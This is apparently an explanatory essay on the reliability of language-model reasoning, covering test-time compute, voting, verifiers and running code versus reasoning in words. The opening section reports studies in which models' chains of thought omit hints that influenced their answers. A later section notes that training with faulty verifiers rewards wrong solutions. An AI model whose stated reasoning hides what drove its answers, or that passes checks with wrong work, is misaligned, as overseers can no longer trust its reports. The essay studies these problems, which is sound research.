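Some researchers reply that experiments like these use problems that are too easy. If a model can answer without writing anything down, its chain of thought may leave out whatever determined its answer. On a harder problem, it would have to write out intermediate results, where a reader could see them. Anthropic raises this possibility about its own study, whose questions didn't require a chain of thought.

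The theoretical results on transformers support the idea for problems such as tracking cups through a long list of swaps. Lanham and colleagues' 2023 results also support it. The last column below gives the share of answers that changed when the researchers cut the chain of reasoning short, averaged over the cutoff points.

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Answers changed by cutting the chain |
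|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% |
| HellaSwag (completing texts) | 71% | 66% | 12% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 82% | 84% | 7% |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 88% | 90% | 5% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 96% | 96% | 2% |

The model's answers tended to depend more on a chain when it did worse without one. But on LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer while improving accuracy by only one point. A model that is almost undecided between two options may also change its answer after any alteration to the text, whether or not it was using the steps.

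Garcia's hardest problems provide more direct evidence. He wrote them so that models could rarely answer from the question alone, and the solutions did not restate the answer at the end. Corrupting the first third of a solution, which contained the quantities needed later, lowered accuracy by 77 percentage points.

The evidence on hints suggests the opposite. Anthropic found that chains mentioned hints less often on harder questions. It also trained Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, expecting Claude to rely more on its chain and so mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

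These results are compatible because they concern different properties. A model has to write down the intermediate results of a long calculation because it can't get the answer otherwise, but it doesn't have to write down a hint, which stays in the prompt where the network can use it at every step. A hint also makes a hard question easy, so the model no longer needs the calculation. The argument from difficulty is therefore some reason to expect the answer to a long calculation to depend on the written steps, but not to expect the written reasoning to list everything that influenced an opinion or a choice between options.

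Which problems count as hard also changes as models improve. Lanham and colleagues found that on most of the tests, larger models' answers depended less on their chains of thought. A model like GPT-6 Astra can do many short tasks without a chain of thought, so it probably doesn't need one for many problems that would have required one in 2023.

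## Can more computing power make the reasoning reliable?

A developer who wants a model to solve the warehouse problem more often can train a better model, let the existing one reason for longer, or ask it several times and compare the answers. All three take computing power. Training compute is used to set the model's parameters, and the developer pays for it once. Test-time compute is used to answer questions, and somebody pays for it each time. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines test-time scaling as using more compute on each answer without changing the parameters. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this: making several attempts in parallel, improving one attempt in successive rounds, and letting the model adjust the length of its own reasoning.

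Test-time compute can partly replace training compute. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an ordinary model would have needed ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar size on three tests of science and mathematics.

### One model, two scores

The clearest record of progress in 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% with the test's standard harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation behind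 the test. The blogger Zvi quotes an ARC Prize figure of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Many reports gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 99.9% instead. That result is also genuine, but it comes from a different harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI had already shown in July that these two features can greatly improve scores. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every action and lost access to its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

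ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

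With the standard harness, more reasoning effort mostly raised the score, although low effort scored worse than no effort. With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. On this test, memory therefore mattered more than the amount of reasoning. More effort also lowered the cost in most cases, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves.

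ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare different companies' models, and the adapter as a measure of what a model can do with its provider's own features. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% mixes these two kinds of test. The 99.9% is the highest of six similar results. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports suspicion about a draft announcement that gave 98.6%, but ARC Prize's results include both 98.6% and 99.9%, at different effort levels.

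The other prominent result is in mathematics, where OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of expert-level problems. Live Science lists much lower scores for Astra on other tests, with 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests system administration and software engineering, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks with many steps. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long documents. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real situations.

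Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, says in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* that close to a trillion dollars of spending hasn't fixed language models' reasoning failures. He cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that classifies these failures, but a classification can't show how often they happen or whether they still occur in the newest models. Scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% under the same harness, which suggests that reasoning has improved. Marcus's claim that models still make foolish errors is better supported, since even GPT-6.2 Astra didn't get all the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam right.

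These scores can't show how much of the progress came from computing power, because each new model also differs from the last in its data and training methods.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning made R1-Zero far better at competition mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether such training teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use existing ones more often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the second view. It reports that the base model (before reinforcement learning) could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning, and that the range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training continues. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's solutions, could add new patterns of reasoning.

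Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. On average, it solves 5% of them on one attempt and 99.4% at least once in a hundred attempts, a measure called pass@100. After training, it always solves seven of the problems and never solves the other three, so it scores 70% however many attempts it gets. Its pass@100 has fallen, but the model is now far better for a user who asks once, and its answers to those seven problems are perfectly reliable.

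*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, arguing that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Ord mentions another counterargument, that reasoning models beat their base models in mathematics and science even with thinking turned off. This result fits either view, because a model that had only become more consistent would also score higher on a single attempt. A high pass@k for the base model can also include lucky guesses, as with the coffee mugs.

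This dispute matters for reliability mainly on problems the base model almost never solves. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more dependable, more of it won't help on those problems.

### Voting over several attempts

Suppose a user asks a model the same question five times and takes the answer that at least three attempts agree on. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a majority is right is

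$$P = \sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{5-i}.$$

At $p = 0.7$, this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. At $p = 0.4$, it comes to about 32%, which is worse than asking once.

| Questions | One attempt | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of a correct attempt | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% chance of a correct attempt | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| a test with equal numbers of both | 55% | 58% | 57% |

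With enough votes, the model would get all of the first kind right and none of the second, so its score on the mixed test would fall to 50%, lower than without voting. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) cites earlier research that found this pattern in real models, where voting can lower accuracy on hard tasks and, on a mixture of tasks, more votes can first raise accuracy and then lower it.

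The correct answer can still win a vote without a majority if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the warehouse problem, 93,808, in 40% of attempts, and arithmetic slips lead every other attempt to a different wrong answer. In five attempts, the correct answer is the most common whenever it appears at least twice, which happens 66% of the time, and adding more attempts raises that figure. But if every other attempt misreads the question and gives 99,223, adding more attempts makes that wrong answer more likely to win. Voting therefore reduces random errors but reinforces systematic ones, so a user who sees 24 out of 25 attempts agree can't tell from the count alone whether they used the right method or made the same mistake.

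Voting also works only when software can compare the answers, as it can with numbers and multiple-choice questions. It doesn't work for an essay or a legal opinion, because no two attempts will match.

### Are the errors random or systematic?

The value of voting depends on which kind of error a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by asking each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

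$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time to 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent.

Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. If its wrong answers all go to one option, variance makes up 40% of the error under the squared-error version of the measure. If they are spread evenly over the three wrong options, variance makes up 60%. Voting would help only in the second case, because the correct answer is then the most common one.

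Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. On questions that led to longer reasoning, a larger share of the error was random. Because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, the team also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were considerably less consistent. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the random share of the errors shrank on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

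The team also tested averaging directly, using 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged, as expected from theory.

If errors on hard problems are increasingly random, repeated attempts should remain useful as models improve, but only where someone can make several attempts and choose among them. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't undo its actions, so small random errors may add up over a long task. They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, their tasks had well-defined targets, and they warn that bias could dominate where the training goal is badly specified.

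### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Giving a model a larger reasoning budget usually improves its answers, and Hägele and colleagues found that it also made most models' errors slightly more consistent. However, *s1* (2025) reports that the methods it examined eventually stopped improving results or ran into limits such as the length of the context window. On Humanity's First Exam, extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

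On some tasks, accuracy falls with more computing power. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote trivial questions that include a distraction. One type starts with "You have an apple and an orange", followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. In another type, the distraction is irrelevant Python code.

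The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by setting a budget for the model or by letting it reason freely five times and ranking the five answers by length. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% on the questions about probabilities and to about 80% on those with code. When a question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with a set budget, and it improved with longer reasoning when the question contained code.

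R1's performance fell steeply only when the model determined its own reasoning length. A chain of reasoning may grow long because the model is already going wrong, in which case the length didn't cause the problem. Claude Opus 4 also got worse when the researchers set a larger reasoning budget, which is better evidence that the additional reasoning caused the decline.

In the reasoning chains they could read, the researchers saw models consider the simple answer and then return to the distractions, apparently trying to use every piece of information in the prompt. Familiar wording also misled the models. In one example, the prompt gave the 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there are. The models recognized the famous birthday paradox and applied its complicated solution. Adding distractions helped o3 here, probably because they made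 the paradox harder to recognize.

In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this.

The researchers built these tasks to find failures, and they saw no such decline on ordinary arithmetic problems, including GSM8K. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The results show that longer reasoning can reinforce a wrong approach as well as correct a mistake, but they don't imply that it is generally harmful.

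### A million moves without an error

Voting on complete answers doesn't help with a very long task, because two long attempts that each contain a few slips will almost never match. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) held a vote on every step instead. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without trained reasoning, on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20} - 1$ = 1,048,575 moves.

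The software asked the model for one move at a time. Each prompt gave the rules of the puzzle, the current position, the previous move and a method for finding the next one. If the previous move hadn't moved the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The model replied with the move and the resulting position, which the software put into the next prompt.

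The software sampled replies until one had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right answer is the first to get $k$ votes ahead is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

The whole task requires 1,048,575 correct steps in a row. If one vote in a thousand is wrong, the chance of a perfect run with only one vote per step is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need few extra votes per step.

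The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues tried to make them less correlated by discarding two kinds of reply. They discarded replies longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten once replies passed about 700 tokens. They also discarded replies in the wrong format instead of repairing them. Both measures reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were wrong.

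The system made every move correctly. Most steps needed only three votes, but one took 18. On that step, the model sometimes read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk, disk 14, for the top one. The correct move eventually won the vote, but if most replies had contained that mistake, the system would have chosen an illegal move and the run would have failed.

In Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake earlier in the solution when there were more disks. But in tests by Meyerson and colleagues, adding disks hardly changed the models' error rate per move, probably because each request contained only one position. Reasoning models had no great advantage on such small steps, and GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest expected cost of the proprietary models.

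The system needed a known method, which Meyerson and colleagues supplied because they wanted to test execution, not the discovery of a strategy. But a short program using the same two rules can list all the moves without any voting. Meyerson and colleagues accept this objection and reply that the puzzle is a way to study long tasks in general. Their approach can work elsewhere only if someone can divide the task into steps so small that the model's most common answer to each is the right one. Nobody knows how many important tasks allow this. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the models also decided how to split the problem. With enough votes, they got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

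Much of the system's reliability came from ordinary software, which passed on the positions, counted the votes and rejected any reply that didn't list all 20 disks exactly once. The model only had to apply a rule to one position at a time.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

With a verifier, such as a set of tests for a program, the software can keep sampling until an attempt passes, so the right answer doesn't need to be the most common one.

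Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, and that the verifier passes every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and all of them pass. Of the 900 wrong ones, 45 pass. The verifier therefore accepts 145 attempts, and 100 of them, about 69%, are right. In general, if a share $p$ of attempts is right and the verifier passes a share $f$ of the wrong ones,

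$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}.$$

More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, from 14.5% after one attempt to 79% after ten and over 99.9% after fifty. They don't change the chance that the first accepted attempt is right, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. The verifier raises accuracy from 10% to 69%, but a stronger model that is right 70% of the time would do slightly better with one attempt and no verifier. To reach 95%, the weaker model would need a verifier that passes no more than about 0.6% of wrong attempts.

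Stroebl and colleagues looked for this limit in practice with two sets of programming problems, MBPP and HumanEval, the set on which Chen and colleagues tested Codex. They used each set's original tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. One accepted program was supposed to return only the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

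Accuracy across a whole set of problems can even decline with more attempts. A model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so the programs that pass only after many attempts belong mostly to hard problems, where false successes are more common. To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for an incorrect one that passed the tests, and scored 0 if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, even with no penalty for extra attempts. In the example above, an accepted answer would be worth 0.69 − 4 × 0.31, or about −0.55, on average, so it would be better not to use the model.

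The study used models from 2024 or earlier, and poor tests for some of the problems caused most of the effect. But the formula applies to any model and any verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers, including another language model used as a judge. The problem also affects training, since reinforcement learning with a faulty verifier rewards some wrong solutions. A proof checker avoids this problem because it doesn't accept invalid proofs.

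### Who pays for longer reasoning?

A vote among five answers takes about five times as much computing power as a single answer, and this extra computing is needed for every question. Ord argues that this is a general problem with recent progress. He says reinforcement learning has mainly allowed models to make good use of longer reasoning, which improves results "at a steep cost every time the AI system is deployed". He also thinks reinforcement learning brings small gains for the computing power it takes.

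Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a February 2026 reply, agrees with much of this but argues that both claims are overstated. The burden may not last, because the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The data on reinforcement learning are limited, and it has probably become a good deal more efficient since o1 and o3.

GPT-6 Astra cost more to use than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cost of a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 test fell within months. According to Live Science, OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra cost about 75% more per task in Artificial Analysis's general tests, although it used 10% fewer output tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at a cost of $18,817. Less than three months later, according to figures Zvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% for about $4,100, and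 the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% for about $1,500. This is only one test, and developers had strong reasons to do well on it.

Rising costs can also mean that models are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing a model's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research finds that this ratio, measured at each model's 50% time horizon, has not risen across successive leading models. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months. Ord had instead read the evidence as a moderate sign that the hourly cost of AI agents is rising exponentially.

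Redwood's comparison covers tasks that a model completes half the time. A company that needs 99% success would also have to pay for extra attempts, verification and the wrong answers that verification misses.

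## When does running code beat reasoning in words?

The system that made a million Tower of Hanoi moves needed a vote on every step because a language model carried out each one. A model can instead write a program and let an interpreter run it. As in the warehouse problem, this prevents mistakes in calculation but not in understanding the question or choosing a method, so how much it helps depends on which mistakes a model makes.

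### Handing over the calculation

*PAL* (Program-Aided Language models; Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave OpenAI's Codex a few worked solutions in which every step was a line of Python. The solutions left out the final answers because the interpreter would compute them. Codex then wrote a program in the same style for each new question, and the researchers ran it. On GSM8K, accuracy was 65.6% with a chain of thought and 72.0% with programs.

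The gap widened when the researchers replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23% with a chain of thought but only to 61% with programs. They also compared 25 of the chains of thought with those for the original questions, which had small numbers. In 16 cases the wording was nearly identical, so the model had planned the same solution and then got the arithmetic wrong. Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones, so the programs' drop from 72% to 61% must have another cause.

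A majority vote over 40 attempts closed much of the gap between chains of thought and programs on the original questions. Chains of thought reached 78.0% and programs 80.4%. That fits the earlier point that voting removes random slips, though 40 attempts take far more computation than running one short program.

In the same month, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) argued for using programs in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, giving the example of a calculation that repeats 50 times. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of getting all 50 right, while a program needs only a loop of a few lines. Their largest gains came on questions about company accounts, which often involve numbers in the millions. On one set of these questions, FinQA, Codex's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 64.5%, and GPT-4's from 58.2% to 74.0%.

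Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, using a calculator to correct the equations in a chain of thought. This raised Codex's accuracy on GSM8K only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when the model wrote programs. They attribute the small gain to the rigid software that applied the corrections, which missed many of the errors.

Logic problems allow the same division of labour. In two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, a model translates the text into formal logic and a solver works out what follows. Take the statements "Every sealed crate is heavy" and "Crate 7 is not heavy", with the question whether crate 7 is sealed. The model might write

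$$\forall x\,(\text{Sealed}(x) \rightarrow \text{Heavy}(x)), \qquad \neg\,\text{Heavy}(\text{crate 7}).$$

The solver adds the assumption that crate 7 is sealed, derives that it is heavy, and reaches a contradiction, so the answer is no. If the model writes the first statement backwards, as "every heavy crate is sealed", no contradiction follows and the solver returns "undetermined".

### Which questions have something to compute?

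One common-sense test question asks where along a river an upright cup would fill with water when it isn't raining. The answer is a waterfall, and there is no obvious program one could write to find it. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that writing out the steps in words rarely helps with such questions either.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" collects 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers. On average, chain of thought raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or keeping track of objects), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without. The paper's own tests, with 14 models and 20 datasets, gave similar results. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals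 sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Exceptions included a set of murder mysteries written to require several steps of inference in ordinary language.

To find out why chains of thought help with mathematics and logic, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. They had models write a formal plan for each problem, as a Python program for mathematics or a set of logical statements for logic. In one condition, the model gave its answer straight after the plan. In another, it worked through the plan step by step. In a third, the researchers passed the plan to the Python interpreter or to Z3, a logic solver.

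On many of the tests, writing a plan and then answering immediately gave only a small part of the gain. Models did much better when they worked through the plan in words, and in most cases better still when software ran it. The researchers conclude that a chain of thought is a "poor (but universal) approximation" to a solver. It is universal in that it can also deal with questions that nobody knows how to formalize, and with questions where the model's formal plan contains a syntax error. When the software couldn't read a plan, the researchers counted the answer as wrong, or guessed at random if the question was multiple choice.

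These were models prompted to write out their steps, and the study came before reasoning models became common.

### One program, run in two ways

Most comparisons between words and code change two things at once: how the model writes down its solution, and what carries the solution out. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these on a larger scale. They used 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, including long sums, shortest paths, and choosing the best combination of items under constraints. Six models attempted every problem three times in each of three ways:

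| What the model wrote | What carried out the steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning in words | the model | 17.21% |
| a Python program, then a simulation of it in words | the model | 17.37% |
| the same Python program | a Python interpreter | 48.84% |

Switching from words to code raised accuracy by 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61, so the true effect may be zero. Running the program instead of having the model simulate it raised accuracy by 31.47 points, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71. Both intervals come from comparing results on the same problems, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

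The 31.47 points are the balance of two effects. Let $C$ be the event that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it, $e$ the chance that the model simulates such a program wrongly, and $r$ the chance that the model reaches the right answer although its program is wrong. Then

$$\text{gain from running} = P(C)\,e - P(\text{not } C)\,r.$$

The first term, cases where a model worked through a correct program but got the wrong answer, was 33.08%. Since 48.84% of the programs were correct, this happened with about two-thirds of them (33.08/48.84). The second term, cases where the program was wrong but the model still found the right answer, was 1.61%, or about 3% of the wrong programs (1.61/51.16). That 3% may overstate the models' ability to repair a program, because a model may have ignored its program and solved the problem directly.

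Tong and colleagues also tested whether reasoning in words contains something that a program leaves out. They had models translate their programs into prose and then answer the questions with that prose in the prompt. The models were about as accurate as they were with their own prose, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, scored 52.0% with translated prose, 56.5% with its own and 39.0% with neither, so the translation may have lost a little.

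### How far does that result reach?

The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Running the code raised each model's score by 23 to 37 points. But the researchers chose tasks that suit programs, with exact inputs and a single answer that software can check.

The interpreter also had access to five scientific libraries, including PuLP, which finds the best combination of choices under given constraints. A program can call PuLP in a few lines, but a model that simulates those lines in words has no written steps to follow, because the algorithm is inside the library. Some of the advantage of running code on the hardest problems may therefore come from ready-made algorithms, not just from accurate execution.

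The gains differed widely between groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Problems | In words | Simulated | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| problems with no known fast method, such as the shortest round trip | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| tasks whose work grows with the square of the input | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| selection and text matching | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
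| ten tasks including sorting and scheduling | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is suspicious because sorting takes one line of Python, which Claude Haiku 4.5 can certainly write. Every model scored exactly zero in all three conditions, probably because the test required an answer format the models weren't told about. These zeros lower all three totals without favouring any of them.

Two stronger models took a shorter test of 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% when it reasoned in words, 41.4% when it simulated its programs and 54.0% when Python ran them. The last score covers only 324 problems, apparently because the researchers left out programs that gave no readable result. Counting those as failures would lower it to 50.0%, which is 8.6 points above simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but these scores can't be compared because they cover 330, 158 and 138 problems.

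### School problems with new names and numbers

On easier problems, a strong model makes too few calculation errors for an interpreter to help much. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a thousand pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, each a GSM8K original and a version with different names and numbers. The model solved them in words, with a single program, or with code written one step at a time, seeing each step's result before writing the next.

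| Method | Originals right | New versions right | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chain of thought | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| one program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| code step by step | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

A perfect executor could have raised the chain of thought's score on the original problems by at most 2.1 points. Both code methods scored slightly lower than chain of thought, and changing the names and numbers altered their results more often. Kutakh found that the differences in how often results changed weren't statistically significant (p = 0.096).

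The thousand pairs provide weaker evidence than a thousand separate problems would, because GSM-Symbolic has only 100 originals and each appears about ten times in the sample. One confusing problem can therefore have a large effect on the results. In this problem, Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean 40 fewer than he bought or 40 fewer than he now has. On the 11 new versions of it, each code method failed 9 times and the chain of thought failed twice. Across all new versions, the single program got 11 fewer answers right than the chain of thought, and this problem accounts for 7 of those 11.

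The answer key also looks wrong in places. All three methods failed every version of a problem about filling a 111-foot flower bed with plants that are a foot wide and need 1.5 feet between them. Pat already has 17 plants and pays $6 for each new one. The models answered about $162, while the key gives $342. Dividing 111 by 2.5 feet (a plant and a gap) gives 44 plants, of which Pat must buy 27 for $162. Getting $342 requires dividing by 1.5, which ignores the width of the plants. The models' reading seems better than the key's. Kutakh treats it as a likely misunderstanding, though he suggests testing such problems on people.

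An older test, on models that are now obsolete, suggests that whether code beats reasoning in words depends on how a problem is changed. According to Kutakh, *GSM-Plus* (2024) found that changing the numbers lowered accuracy by 11.8% for models that wrote programs and 14.0% for those that reasoned in words. Adding irrelevant information lowered accuracy by 41% to 44% for the models that wrote programs, compared with 32% to 39% for the others. This is plausible, since an interpreter calculates accurately with large numbers but can't detect that a number is irrelevant.

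### Textbook calculations in environmental science

Harder calculations leave more room for improvement. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 436 problems from 13 textbooks on subjects such as air pollution and cloud physics. The model either reasoned in prose and gave a number, or wrote a Python function that the researchers ran. Answers within 5% of the reference value counted as right, and a problem with several parts counted only if every part was right.

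| Model | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, with reasoning | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, with reasoning | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.5, without reasoning | 90.8% | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, without reasoning | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, without reasoning | 79.4% | 80.3% |

Code was ahead in four cases and slightly behind in two, and the gap never exceeded 3 points. These models evidently calculate well enough in prose for most textbook problems. The interpreter helped most with a few long problems. GPT-5.5 with reasoning returned no answer in seven prose attempts on the three problems that needed the most calculation, because its derivations reached the output limit. It solved all three with code. Those seven attempts account for about half a point of its two-point gap.

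Some problems require repeating a calculation until the result settles. To find the size of an airborne particle, for example, you may need a correction factor that depends on the size, so you guess a size, compute the factor, recompute the size and repeat. When models worked in prose, they often stopped after one round or only noted that more were needed, whereas in code they could write a loop that ran until the value stopped changing. Prose also took about 1.5 times as many tokens over a full run.

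The same study adds to a 2024 finding by Sprague and colleagues that a chain of thought mainly helps with execution. In its tests with code, Python did the final arithmetic whether reasoning was on or off, yet turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.5's score from 90.8% to 97.6% and that of the small Qwen-3.5-9B from 63.4% to 76.9%. Most of that gain must come from better programs, so trained reasoning seems to improve planning as well. It may also matter that textbook physics requires more planning than school arithmetic does.

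### A perfect run of the wrong program

One of Kutakh's problems concerns Mike, who had five pen pals and stopped writing to two of them. The others each send him two letters a week, each five pages long, and he "responds in kind". He takes six minutes to write a page. How many hours a week does he spend writing? Three pen pals, two letters and five pages make 30 pages, which take 180 minutes, or 3 hours. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code step by step, it answered 6 on all eight runs of the original problem. Kutakh suspects that it counted the letters Mike receives as well as those he writes. A program with that mistake might look like this:

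```python
pen_pals = 5 - 2
pages = pen_pals * 2 * 5
minutes = pages * 6 * 2   # letters sent and received
print(minutes / 60)
```

Python prints 6.0 every time. Seeing the result of each step didn't help the model, because no step produced an error message. The model got the problem right every time when it used a chain of thought or a single program, so using code wasn't in itself the cause of the failure.

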